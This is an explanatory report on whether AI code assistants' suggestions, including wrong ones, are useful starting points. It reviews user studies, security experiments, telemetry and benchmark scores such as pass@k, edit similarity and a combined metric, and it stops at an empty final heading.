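# Are AI code suggestions useful starting points, and how can their value be measured?

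## What does it mean for a suggestion to be a useful starting point?

An AI code assistant is a program that writes code for a programmer to use. It runs on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. The programmer supplies context, such as the file on the screen or a request in plain English, and the assistant offers a suggestion, which is code the programmer can accept, edit or discard. Suggestions range from the rest of a half-typed line to a change across many files.

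Many AI code suggestions are wrong or incomplete. Programmers often keep them anyway as a starting point, because fixing the code looks quicker than writing it from scratch. It is hard to establish whether they benefit from this. Researchers and companies have run suggested code through automatic tests, counted how often programmers accept it, timed people working with and without an assistant, and asked programmers to rate suggestions. The results do not always agree, partly because these methods measure different things.

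### The forms a suggestion takes

An inline completion appears in grey at the cursor while the programmer types. Long before language models, code editors had a simpler version that matched names already in the project. In an example from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a programmer has defined a function called `add_two_numbers` and later types `add_tw`, and an ordinary editor offers the remaining letters. An AI assistant can also suggest the function's body, proposing `return a + b` when given only the function's name and its two inputs, a and b.

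In VS Code, a widely used editor, a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, which appears as grey text, or Escape to dismiss it. Other commands accept only the next word or line. Ignoring the suggestion and typing on also rejects it. Programmers normally have to accept a suggestion before they can edit it, so "accepted" code can include code they rewrote a moment later.

With a chat assistant, the programmer describes what the code should do, and the assistant replies with code and, usually, an explanation. These suggestions tend to be larger than inline completions and, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025), often include whole functions. In the simplest setup, the chat runs in a web browser, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by copying it into the project or discards it by not copying it. The programmer can also edit the copied code or ask for another version.

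Newer editors write the assistant's changes directly into the project's files and mark each one with a choice of Keep or Undo. According to VS Code's guide *Review and revert agent changes*, these edits are already on disk while the programmer decides. They therefore stay if the programmer does nothing, whereas an inline completion disappears.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a task with little supervision. Its suggestion often arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people review before merging it into the project's code. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that can study a project, write a plan and change the code on a branch (a separate line of work) before it opens a pull request. Merging the request counts as acceptance, and closing it unmerged discards the work. Before either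 happens, a reviewer can ask the agent for revisions in a comment or edit the branch directly. GitHub tells users to review the agent's work thoroughly. If a project requires a set number of approvals before a merge, approval from the person who asked for the pull request does not count.

Agents are the newest of these tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the release of GitHub Copilot, which made inline completion popular, to June 2021 and that of ChatGPT to November 2022. Agent-like programs followed in 2023, but their models were too weak to sustain the work. The best model resolved 1.96% of the software tasks in the SWE-bench benchmark.

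Developers have since shifted quickly toward agents. In March 2025, the code editor Cursor had 2.5 times as many people using inline completion as using agents, but by early 2026 it had twice as many using agents, according to company data reported by InfoQ (2026). JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% daily. On GitHub, agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, when they drafted 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The true share may be higher because GitHub can count only the agents it detects, as Rojas (2026) noted in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

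### Four senses of "useful"

These figures show that agents are popular, but, as EconoTimes observed of GitHub's counts, they do not measure the quality or usefulness of the software. Someone who calls a suggestion useful may mean that the code is correct, that the programmer likes it, that the programmer keeps it, or that the programmer is better off because of it. A suggestion can be useful in any one of these senses but not the others, and each sense requires different evidence.

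Correctness is usually judged with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check what it does. In a practice exercise from VS Code's guide to inline completion, the programmer asks for a function that adds up the numbers in a list, then tries it on three cases: 1, 2 and 3 should give 6, an empty list should give 0, and −2 and 5 should give 3. Researchers call code functionally correct if it passes every test in a given set. The label depends on the set, since a function that failed only on very long lists would pass all three tests. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* that code that passes may still be hard to read or maintain, or contain security flaws.

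Dibia and colleagues at Microsoft defined a suggestion's value as a programmer's rating of whether the code would be a useful starting point. Participants rated the code while imagining that they had the task to do. Nobody then did the task, so each rating is a prediction by someone with relevant experience.

Evidence of what programmers keep comes from telemetry, the usage data that an editor collects as people work. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied logs from the August 2022 version of Copilot. The logs recorded when each suggestion was shown, accepted or rejected, along with the suggestion itself and the prompt, which is the portion of code the model had received. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, had fuller records of 66,329 interactions at a large technology company, which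 also covered how long each suggestion took to appear, what fraction of it the programmer accepted, and how the programmer changed it before the next one arrived. Logs like these yield the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that the programmer accepts.

The logs don't record what the programmer does between two entries. Someone who pauses for forty seconds after a suggestion appears may be checking it, thinking about the problem or reading documentation. Mozannar and colleagues note that a rejected suggestion may still be useful. For instance, it might remind the programmer of an approach that they then write in their own way.

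A suggestion's benefit to the programmer is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Tests, ratings and logs record only what happened, such as whether the code ran, how the programmer rated it and whether the lines stayed in the file. What would have happened without the suggestion, called the counterfactual, is not observed. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and finishes in half an hour, the suggestion may have saved twenty minutes or wasted ten. Repeating the task without help would not show which, because the programmer has already solved the problem once and will be faster.

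Researchers therefore use other people or other tasks to estimate what would have happened without AI, and skipping that step can produce a false conclusion. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Without that comparison, the study could have wrongly attributed the change to agents. The comparison did link agents to a large change in pull request descriptions, which grew by 76.8%.

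### Net value

The fourth sense can be put as a sum. The net value of a suggestion is the time the task would have taken without it, minus the time it took with it:

net value = time without the suggestion − (waiting + reading + editing + debugging)

Mozannar and colleagues set out a formula of this type to decide when an assistant should show a suggestion. It uses expected times, since nobody knows in advance how long reading or editing will take. It also accounts for the case in which the programmer reads the suggestion, rejects it and writes the code themselves.

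Suppose a function takes 10 minutes to write by hand. A suggestion appears at once, the programmer spends 1 minute reading it and 3 minutes editing it, and the result works. The net value is 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 minutes. If the programmer had read the suggestion and rejected it, the function would have taken 11 minutes, for a net value of −1 minute. One good suggestion therefore saves as much time as six bad ones waste. Mozannar and colleagues' rule gives the same break-even point. It divides the time spent waiting and reading by the difference between the time to write the code after a rejection and the time to edit it after an acceptance. Here that is 1 ÷ (10 − 3), so the assistant should not show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below one in seven.

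That calculation assumes the programmer can tell good code from bad by reading it. Suppose instead there is a chance p that the edited code still contains a bug the programmer missed, which takes 20 minutes to find and repair later. The expected saving becomes 6 − 20p minutes. With a 10% chance of a bug it is 4 minutes, at 30% it is zero, and at 50% the programmer loses 4 minutes on average.

At the break-even point, p = 0.3, the programmer saves 6 minutes seven times out of ten and loses 14 minutes each of the other three times. Most suggestions feel like a success even though together they save no time overall, and if the bugs surface weeks later, the programmer may never connect them with the assistant. This is one reason to be careful with people's impressions of how much time they save.

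The comparison with writing by hand also applies to bugs, since people write them too. If the handwritten function would have hidden the same kind of bug with probability q, the expected saving is 6 − 20(p − q) minutes. An assistant that makes such mistakes as often as its user therefore still saves the full 6 minutes on average.

Wrong code can therefore be useful. In an example from Dibia and colleagues, a suggested function for counting even and odd numbers fails its unit tests, but programmers judged it useful because one short addition, taking the absolute value of a number, fixes it. An error that is easy to see and fix adds little reading and editing time, and the programmer can still use the rest of the code.

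Code that is nearly right can be less useful than code with obvious flaws. Suppose the same 10-minute function arrives looking finished, so the programmer reads it for 1 minute and changes nothing. If the code is correct, the programmer saves 9 minutes, more than in the first example. But if there is an even chance that it hides a bug that takes 20 minutes to find and fix, the expected saving is 9 − 10 = −1 minute, and the programmer would have done better with the visibly flawed version that took 3 minutes to correct. A suggestion's value therefore depends on how long its remaining errors take to find and fix, which a count of errors does not measure.

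These terms are hard to estimate. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict reading time from Copilot's logs, their best model explained only 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), barely better than predicting the median time for every suggestion. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They judged it infeasible to compute the full value, so they used the probability of acceptance instead. Most measures of usefulness are also proxies, observable quantities that should rise and fall with net value.

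### The SPACE framework

Net value in minutes covers only one programmer and one task. It therefore also omits the effect on colleagues who must review the code or maintain it later, and anything the programmer learned or enjoyed. In 2021, before AI assistants became common, Forsgren, Storey and colleagues argued in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* that no single number can capture how productive developers are, and proposed assessing productivity along five dimensions.

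| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled, healthy and happy developers are in their work | Survey answers on burnout |
| Performance | Whether the software does what it should, and what results from it | Reliability, absence of bugs |
| Activity | Counts of actions and outputs | Number of pull requests |
| Communication and collaboration | How people and teams work together | Quality of code reviews |
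| Efficiency and flow | Progress with few interruptions or delays | Uninterrupted working time |

One suggestion can improve one dimension of productivity and worsen another. For example, a large pull request from an agent raises its owner's activity but may interrupt two reviewers. Forsgren and colleagues recommend measuring at least three of the dimensions and including at least one survey measure. They warn especially against relying on activity, which can rise because tools have improved or because people are working longer hours to get around bad ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some activity counts rose at companies where developers were close to burnout.

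The warning applies to some current figures. Cursor's "productivity index" for 2026 has two components: the number of AI edits per developer, which nearly tripled after the first week of January, and the median size of a pull request, which more than doubled. Both measure activity. Larger pull requests could mean that developers are finishing bigger pieces of work, or that each reviewer has twice as much to read.

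## Do programmers find wrong code useful?

Many programmers find wrong code useful, including some who gain no measurable advantage from it. In one experiment, programmers who started from faulty code ended with fewer errors than when they worked alone. In others, wrong suggestions slowed people down or left security flaws in their work. Most of these studies took place between 2021 and 2023, with models that made far more mistakes than current ones, so the studies are better evidence of how people handle wrong code than of how often people receive it now.

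### The first version of Copilot

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) compared Copilot with IntelliSense, VS Code's ordinary completion feature, which suggests only one name or keyword at a time. At the time, Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model that solved 29% of the problems in a Python test on its first attempt.

The participants were 23 university students and one software engineer. Each had 20 minutes for a Python task with Copilot and 20 minutes for a different task with IntelliSense, and could search the web during both. The easiest task was to delete the first and last columns of a data file. The medium task was to collect every link on a web page, and the hardest was to draw a chart of shampoo sales with a given size, title and date format.

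Nineteen participants preferred Copilot, and 23 said it was more helpful. Their results with it were no better:

| | Copilot | IntelliSense | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness rating, out of 7 | 6.16 | 4.45 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Unfinished tasks, out of 24 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Average time for finished tasks | 9 min 18 s | 10 min 23 s | No (p = 0.53) |

Only eight people attempted each task with each tool, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The average times also leave out unfinished tasks, which makes Copilot look better because more people failed with it. If each unfinished task counts as 20 minutes, both tools average between 11 and 12 minutes.

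Participants called Copilot's code a useful starting point because it gave them something to work on instead of an empty file. They said even wrong code could point them in the right direction, which helped most when they didn't know how to begin. Copilot also saved them from searching the web for routine code. But their ratings covered all of Copilot's suggestions, including correct ones. For four participants, Copilot wrote almost all the code for the task, with little or nothing to fix, so the study doesn't show how participants would have rated the wrong suggestions alone.

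When the code was wrong, twelve participants tried to repair it. They found this difficult because they hadn't written the code and had little idea where the bug might be. Five of the twelve were willing to try only if the code was easy to read. Seven participants said they would rewrite everything themselves without trying to repair it. One had accepted a complete function, found that part of it didn't work, and deleted it all because they didn't understand it well enough to debug it.

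Wrong code from Copilot led to three of the five failures. In each case, the participant noticed the error but underestimated how long it would take to fix. One participant was collecting links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression, a pattern for finding text. It is extremely hard to write a pattern that picks out links reliably. A better method is to read the links from the output of a parser, a program that works out the structure of the page. The participant kept the regular expression and was still trying to fix it when time ran out. All eight people who did this task with IntelliSense finished it.

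A bad suggestion can waste time on debugging and also keep the programmer from considering a better approach. Without the suggestion, a programmer in this position might have searched the web and found the parser in a minute or two.

### Faulty translations at IBM

In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues at IBM (2021) had already asked whether software engineers would want code that was likely to contain mistakes. They studied translation from one programming language to another, which companies need when they modernise old software. They used TransCoder, a model whose first attempt at translating Java into Python was correct only 35% of the time in its developers' tests.

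The researchers interviewed 11 IBM engineers and showed them a real TransCoder translation. It contained an error in a loop that made the function return wrong values, and an extra space in an error message. Many of the engineers said a translation like this would still be useful. They thought correcting small mistakes would be easier than typing everything out again, and they expected to review and test the code anyway, as they would a colleague's.

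The engineers tolerated wrong code only up to a point. One, who would otherwise accept any sort of head start, said, "If it's egregiously wrong then no, I'd rather do it myself." Another didn't want to keep stopping to fix things unrelated to the main problem. None of the engineers had come across a code-generating AI system before, so the interviews record what they expected to find useful and don't show that the translations would have saved time.

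Weisz, Muller and colleagues then tested this in *Better Together?* (2022) with 32 people who wrote code at IBM. Each participant translated two data structures from Java to Python, one alone and one with access to TransCoder's translations. They had 30 minutes for each, which the researchers knew was too short to finish. TransCoder's translations were poor, with between 11% and 67% of the methods (functions that belong to a data structure) correct in each one.

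Participants produced better code with TransCoder's flawed output than without it. Their code had 0.31 errors per line, compared with 0.63 when they worked alone, and 51% of their methods were correct, compared with 31%. Part of the gain came from the time limit, because missing code and documentation counted as errors and TransCoder had already supplied most of both.

Whether people improved the code they received is less clear. On average, 47% of the methods in TransCoder's translations were already correct, and participants as a group did not raise that share significantly. They did somewhat better on errors per line. Seventeen of the 32 ended with a lower error rate than the best translation they had been given, six stayed within the range of their translations, and nine ended with a slightly higher rate than their worst translation. Many participants never ran their code, although running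 it would have revealed many of the errors.

Wrong code was more useful than no code in this experiment, but people did better when the code was less wrong. The researchers gave half the participants better translations and half worse ones. People with the better translations finished with 0.22 errors per line, compared with 0.40 for the others.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why flawed code helped at IBM but made no clear difference in the Copilot study. A translator starts with a working program, so someone has already chosen the approach and divided the code into methods. Participants could check the Python against the Java line by line, and some did. Participants using Copilot had to judge whether the whole approach made sense, with nothing to compare it with. The experiments also measured different things. Weisz and colleagues counted errors after a fixed half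 hour, while Vaithilingam and colleagues recorded whether people finished and how long they took.

### Beginners who follow wrong suggestions

A programmer with a plan can compare a suggestion with it, but beginners often have no plan yet. For *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) watched 19 beginners use Copilot for the first time. The students were in the last week of an introductory C++ course. They had 30 minutes to write a program, based on the game Minesweeper, that counted the mines around each empty square of a grid.

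Some students accepted a Copilot suggestion, changed it, deleted it and then did the same with the next one, without a clear direction. Prather and colleagues call this "drifting". Adapting wrong code could take a student further from a solution. Thirteen of the 19 students deleted code they had just accepted at least once, without having changed it, which suggests that they had not read it carefully first. Several complained that large blocks of suggested code kept interrupting their thinking.

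Other students benefited. One saw Copilot handle a case they had not thought of and realised their program needed to deal with it. Some used suggestions to get unstuck. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the class would have done better without Copilot.

Chat assistants can produce a similar pattern. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) describes a study in which 37 first-semester students at the University of Hamburg worked on a Java exercise in late 2023. They could use a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The main problem was to make given code fail with a particular error, which required the students to trace how the code worked. The researchers chose this problem because ChatGPT could not reliably solve it.

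Twenty-three students used the chatbot. It attempted the main problem 80 times, and only 8.8% of its solutions were correct. Many students fell into a cycle of submitting the chatbot's code, seeing it fail, asking for a fix and submitting the new version. Rahe and Maalej examined the changes students made between submissions after consulting the chatbot. In 54.3% of cases, the new submission was the chatbot's code with no substantive changes.

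This made it hard for students to build on what they had. Their code stayed 82% the same on average between two attempts when they worked without the chatbot, because they corrected it a little at a time. The figure fell to 64% when they consulted the chatbot, because they often switched to a different solution. Students who got several wrong answers in a row therefore started several solutions and made little progress on any of them.

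Only two of the students' 177 messages to the chatbot asked it to explain an answer that had turned out to be incorrect. Yet when students asked about general ideas, such as when a particular type of error occurs in Java, 88% of its answers were right. The chatbot was therefore much better at giving information about the problem than at solving it.

Students who used the chatbot averaged 26 minutes on the exercise, and those who didn't averaged 15. This doesn't prove that the chatbot slowed them down, since struggling students may have been more likely to use it. Among students who completed the exercise, the time difference was not significant. The researchers had also chosen the exercise so that the model would fail. The experiment shows how students can respond when an assistant keeps failing, but a stronger model would have solved the exercise, and the cycle might never have begun.

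### Two security experiments with different results

In all these cases, people could find out that the code was wrong by running it. Security flaws are harder to notice because a program can do everything its author wanted and still be open to attack. Two experiments from 2022 tested whether assistants lead people to write more of these flaws and reached different conclusions.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short problems that required some care about security. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. People with the assistant wrote less secure answers on four of the five problems, but the difference was statistically significant on only two of those four, which involved encryption and a database.

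The database problem was to write a function that stores a student's name and age. The assistant often suggested joining the name directly to the text of a database command. That works with ordinary names, but an attacker can enter a "name" that contains a command, and the database will run it. The safe method keeps the name separate from the command. In the group with the assistant, 36% of answers (12 of 33) had this weakness, compared with 7% (1 of 14) in the other group.

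On every problem, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on average than the other group did. One participant, asked to write a function that signs messages, got code from the assistant that worked but was insecure. The participant wrote some tests that checked whether the code could sign a message, saw it pass and submitted it.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found no such harm. Fifty-eight people, nearly all of them students, wrote a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an assistant. The group with the assistant averaged slightly fewer severe security flaws per line of code, and the researchers concluded that its rate was at most 10% higher than the other group's. Among functions that passed a basic set of tests, the average was again lower with the assistant, but the statistical test narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

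| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly undergraduates, with 15% professionals | 58, nearly all undergraduates or postgraduates |
| Work | Five separate problems in Python, JavaScript and C | One program in C, made up of 11 functions |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Tests | Participants wrote their own | Researchers supplied a basic set |
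| Assistant | Codex model in a separate panel | Less powerful Codex model, with suggestions in the editor |
| Main measure | Share of answers that were insecure | Severe flaws per line of code |

Participants in the two experiments were fairly similar, so differences in general experience probably don't explain the results. The supplied tests also don't seem to have protected Sandoval and colleagues' participants against severe flaws, because functions that passed the tests contained about as many, on average, as all the functions that compiled (could be turned into a program).

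A more likely explanation is that people did poorly without help. C makes programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes are common. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, people without the assistant left about two severe flaws in each function that compiled, so suggestions could be quite bad and still be no worse than what these people would have written. People with the assistant wrote about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws, so the suggested code was about as flawed as their own.

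On Perry and colleagues' database problem, only one person in 14 made the dangerous mistake without the assistant, so the assistant could do much more harm there. The calculation of net value also compares the assistant's bugs with those the programmer would have written alone.

The tasks in the two studies also required different knowledge. In three of Perry and colleagues' Python problems, a secure answer depended on a specific fact, such as which library generates safe random numbers. People without the assistant sometimes found these facts by searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less, in which case the AI's suggestions replaced a useful source of warnings. In Sandoval and colleagues' program, most of the danger came from routine memory handling.

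Perry and colleagues' results on their own C problem support the view that the type of task matters. This was the only problem where they found no large overall difference in security, although people with the assistant made one kind of arithmetic error more often. The assistant often replied in JavaScript or another language instead of C, and nobody copied its output directly into their answer, so participants had less opportunity to adopt its mistakes.

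Current assistants use much stronger models, so neither result should carry over to them unchanged. Both groups were also small. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so one more insecure answer to the database problem would have doubled that group's rate from 7% to 14%.

### Code that is almost right

A more recent annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June 2025 (ADTmag, 2026). Asked about their frustrations with AI tools, 66% of developers cited solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code takes longer than expected (VentureBeat, 2025).

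These are percentages of developers, not of suggestions. A developer who accepts fifty good suggestions a week but loses an afternoon to a bad one could reasonably choose "almost right" as a frustration, and so could one who gets almost-right code all day. The survey doesn't show which is more typical, or whether either developer would work faster without the assistant.

Better models won't necessarily end the complaint. If a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of its remaining errors may be subtle. Programmers may also check less carefully after a long run of correct code. The average suggestion could then save more time, while the occasional bad one takes longer to find and fix.

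Developers' answers about trust fit this mixture of benefit and frustration. The share who used AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, as VentureBeat noted. Similarly, 23 of the 24 participants in the Copilot study found its code more helpful than IntelliSense's, but only 10 felt more confident about it. People can make good use of a tool they don't trust if checking its work takes less effort than doing the work themselves.

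The survey is not a random sample and may not represent developers in general, because Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). The figures on almost-right code also date from mid-2025, before many developers moved to agents. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew another 30,903 responses, but its rates of AI use are harder to compare with earlier years because Stack Overflow reworded the question and mentioned agents in it for the first time.

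### When wrong code helps

Together, the experiments suggest that wrong code is most likely to help when the programmer can see the error, the fix affects only a small part of the code, and the overall approach is sound. The function described earlier for counting even and odd numbers, which needed only one short addition, meets all three conditions.

Whether a programmer notices an error depends on how they check for it. The unsafe database function works with a name like "Maria", so a programmer who tries only ordinary names will think it is correct, which makes the suggestion dangerous for them. Someone who knows about this kind of attack would notice the problem on reading the code, or would test it with a hostile name. The suggestion is a good starting point for them, because the fix takes only a line or two and the rest of the function is fine.

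Perry and colleagues found that, among people who had the AI assistant, those who gave secure answers trusted it less than those who gave insecure ones. 86% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. Distrust may have made people check the code more carefully. But people who already knew about security would also have had more reason to distrust the assistant and would have been better at correcting its code.

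Suggestions are easier to fix when they are short. In the Copilot study, participants struggled most with long blocks of code, in which an error could be anywhere. Three of those who completed the hardest task had divided it into parts and asked Copilot for each part separately, so they had less code to search when something failed. Vaithilingam and colleagues thought this made the work more efficient, although three people are too few to be sure.

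An unsound approach can waste more time than an ordinary bug because fixing one error only leads to the next. The participant with the regular expression could see that it was wrong and had only one pattern to change, but no small change would have made it reliable. It can help to check whether the method is sensible before repairing the details. This is easier when translating code because the original program already shows a workable method. A beginner may be unable to tell whether a method is sensible, which is one reason the students in Hamburg kept asking for another fix.

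The same wrong code can be useful to one person and harmful to another. In the IBM experiment, the odds of improving on the AI's translation were about 15 times higher for people who had used Python in the past month than for those whose last use was earlier in the past year. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 32 participants, but recent Python use was the only factor the researchers tested that predicted success. The AI still helped some people with weak Python. Two of them gave up early when they had to work without it, but when they were given its translation, both improved on it. One of the two began by writing tests, which exposed the errors one at a time.

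An assistant can also make its errors easier to see. In the IBM interviews, one version of the tool highlighted the parts of a translation where the model's confidence was lowest, and another offered alternatives for some of those parts. Two of the 11 engineers found the faulty loop because they compared it with an alternative. In the later experiment, however, the half of the participants who received five complete translations instead of one made about as many errors as the other half, and found the work more frustrating and more mentally demanding.

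## Can automatic scores predict what programmers value?

Automatic scores predict part of what programmers value. Programmers nearly always find code useful if it passes a good set of tests, but they also see value in a lot of code that fails. Scores are worse at predicting which of two good models will help people more, and a higher score does not reliably mean faster work.

AI companies depend on these scores because they cannot ask programmers to try every version of a model. Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams report 223 training runs for the model behind Copilot's current inline suggestions, but they tried only 24 versions on users (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026). They narrowed the choice largely by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems marked automatically.

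### How the scores work

HumanEval, the Python test mentioned earlier with Codex, has 164 short problems. Each includes the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, unit tests and a reference solution (a known correct answer).

The usual score on HumanEval is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves when it gets k attempts at each. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes all the tests.

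A larger k makes a model look much better. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 30% for one attempt and 97% for ten. A programmer who received all ten would still have to work out which were right. Inline completion normally shows one suggestion at a time, so pass@1 is closest to what its users experience.

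Other scores compare the model's code with the reference solution and don't run it. Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

edit similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

BLEU, first developed to evaluate machine translation, compares tokens instead of characters. In code, a token is a unit such as a name, a number or a symbol. BLEU measures how many of the suggestion's tokens and short runs of neighbouring tokens also appear in the reference solution.

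Tests and similarity scores can rank the same two suggestions in opposite orders. Suppose the reference solution is `return a + b`, where a and b are numbers:

| Suggestion | Unit tests | Edit similarity | Pairs of neighbouring tokens also in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return b + a` | Pass | 1 − 2/12 = 0.83 | 0 of 3 |
| `return a - b` | Fail | 1 − 1/12 = 0.92 | 1 of 3 |

The correct suggestion looks less like the reference because it has the same names in a different order. Changing one character would fix the wrong one. A programmer might well be happy to start from either, but neither kind of score shows this on its own.

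### What 46 programmers thought of the code

Dibia and colleagues compared these scores with programmers' ratings in 2022, using 60 HumanEval problems and five models (two sizes of CodeGen and three versions of Codex). All five models are now far out of date, so the results no longer show how good AI code is, but they are still useful for comparing the scores with each other.

The participants were software engineers at a large technology company, and 59% of them had never used an AI coding assistant. Each one judged code for 12 problems. For every problem, they saw the description, the tests and two pieces of code in random order. One was the reference solution and the other came from a model. They then answered three questions on five-point scales:

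1. **Accuracy:** Do the two pieces of code do the same thing? Participants did not yet know which one the AI had written.
2. **Value:** Now that they knew, how useful would the AI's code be as a starting point? The top answer meant they would definitely accept it and start from it, and the bottom one that they would not even want to see it.
3. **Effort:** How much work would it take to turn the AI's code into a correct solution like the reference?

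Dibia and colleagues removed three of the 49 participants, who had answered unusually fast and done worse than chance on the accuracy question. That left 46 people and 552 ratings of 290 suggestions. Most suggestions had two ratings, which the researchers averaged. The two raters chose the same point on the scale half the time and were within one point 75% of the time.

Value had a correlation of 0.94 with the effort participants expected, where a high effort score meant little work, and 0.87 with accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The difference is small but statistically significant, so participants cared slightly more about how easy the code would be to fix than about whether it was already right.

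The automatic scores were all further from the value ratings:

| Score | Correlation with value |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.36 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| Unit tests (pass@1) | about 0.61 |

Dibia and colleagues had expected edit similarity to predict effort best, since it measures how many changes are needed. But the tests predicted effort better too, with a correlation of 0.62 against 0.48 for edit similarity. One reason may be that correct code needs no work, even if it looks nothing like the reference.

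Unit tests were much better at identifying useful code than at identifying useless code:

| | At least "somewhat useful" | Less useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| Failed the tests | 90 | 123 | 213 |

Participants gave only 3% of the passing suggestions a low rating, but they found 42% of the failing ones at least somewhat useful. More than half of the 165 suggestions they found useful had failed the tests.

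### Partial credit for code that nearly works

Dibia and colleagues then combined the tests with edit similarity. In their formula, PASS is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails:

combined score = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

Code that passes scores 1, however different it looks from the reference, and code that fails gets its edit similarity as partial credit. The idea is that failing code becomes more useful as it gets closer to a working solution, but working code is no more correct for resembling the reference.

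For example, suppose the function that counts even and odd numbers works through a number digit by digit. It may fail on −12 because the minus sign is not a digit. Taking the absolute value with `abs()` removes the sign. If the reference solution is 200 characters long and this is the only difference, the programmer has to add the five characters of `abs()`, so the edit similarity is 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. The test score is 0, the same as for nonsense, while the combined score is 0.975.

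The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with value. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in programmers' ratings that a score accounts for. The combined score accounts for 49%, up from about 37% with tests alone, which leaves about half the variation unexplained.

Most of the improvement seems to come from recognising bad code. Participants usually gave low ratings to suggestions that failed the tests and had below-median similarity, but their ratings of failing suggestions with high similarity were spread across the whole scale. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the chart is clear.) Edit similarity can help rule out useless suggestions, but it does not separate the near misses that programmers want from those they don't. For example, a missing `abs()` and a wrong sign deep inside a tax calculation can both score 0.975, but the wrong sign could take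 hours to find.

Dibia and colleagues recommend different scores for different purposes. They suggest the combined score for choosing between models, because it is closest to overall value. For an assistant that should interrupt only when its code is very likely to be useful, tests alone are a reasonable filter. Edit similarity is more practical where there are no good tests, or where running unknown code would be a security risk.

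### How far to trust the ratings

Participants did no programming, and they saw the correct answer next to the AI's code, which made the missing `abs()` easy to spot. A programmer at work has to find the error without that help, so the ratings probably overstate how useful near misses are in practice.

The correlation of 0.94 may also be too high. The same person answered the value question and then immediately the effort question about the same code, and people tend to keep such answers consistent. Someone who had just called a suggestion extremely useful would be unlikely to say it needed a lot of work.

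The choice of problems affects the 42% figure. For the strongest model in the study, tests and edit similarity agreed on about 70% of HumanEval problems. Dibia and colleagues were most interested in disagreements, so they chose 20 problems where that model's code passed but had low similarity, 20 where it failed but had high similarity, and only 20 where the scores agreed. The sample therefore had far more disagreement than a random one, and 42% is not the share of failing code that programmers would find useful in everyday work. The sample probably also exaggerates the benefit of combining the scores, since a second score adds most when it differs from the first.

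Similarity scores also penalise a correct solution that takes a different approach, such as a function that calls itself where the reference uses a loop. The combined score avoids this for code that passes the tests. But an unusual solution with one small bug fails the tests and gets little partial credit, even though it may be just as easy to fix. Dibia and colleagues think such cases are fairly rare because both programmers and models tend to write conventional code.

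HumanEval problems are also short and self-contained, whereas real code usually depends on other files. The researchers first tried to use functions from GitHub, but many made little sense without the surrounding code, and the models sometimes reproduced solutions word for word, probably because those solutions were in their training data.

### Newer scores designed to match human judgement

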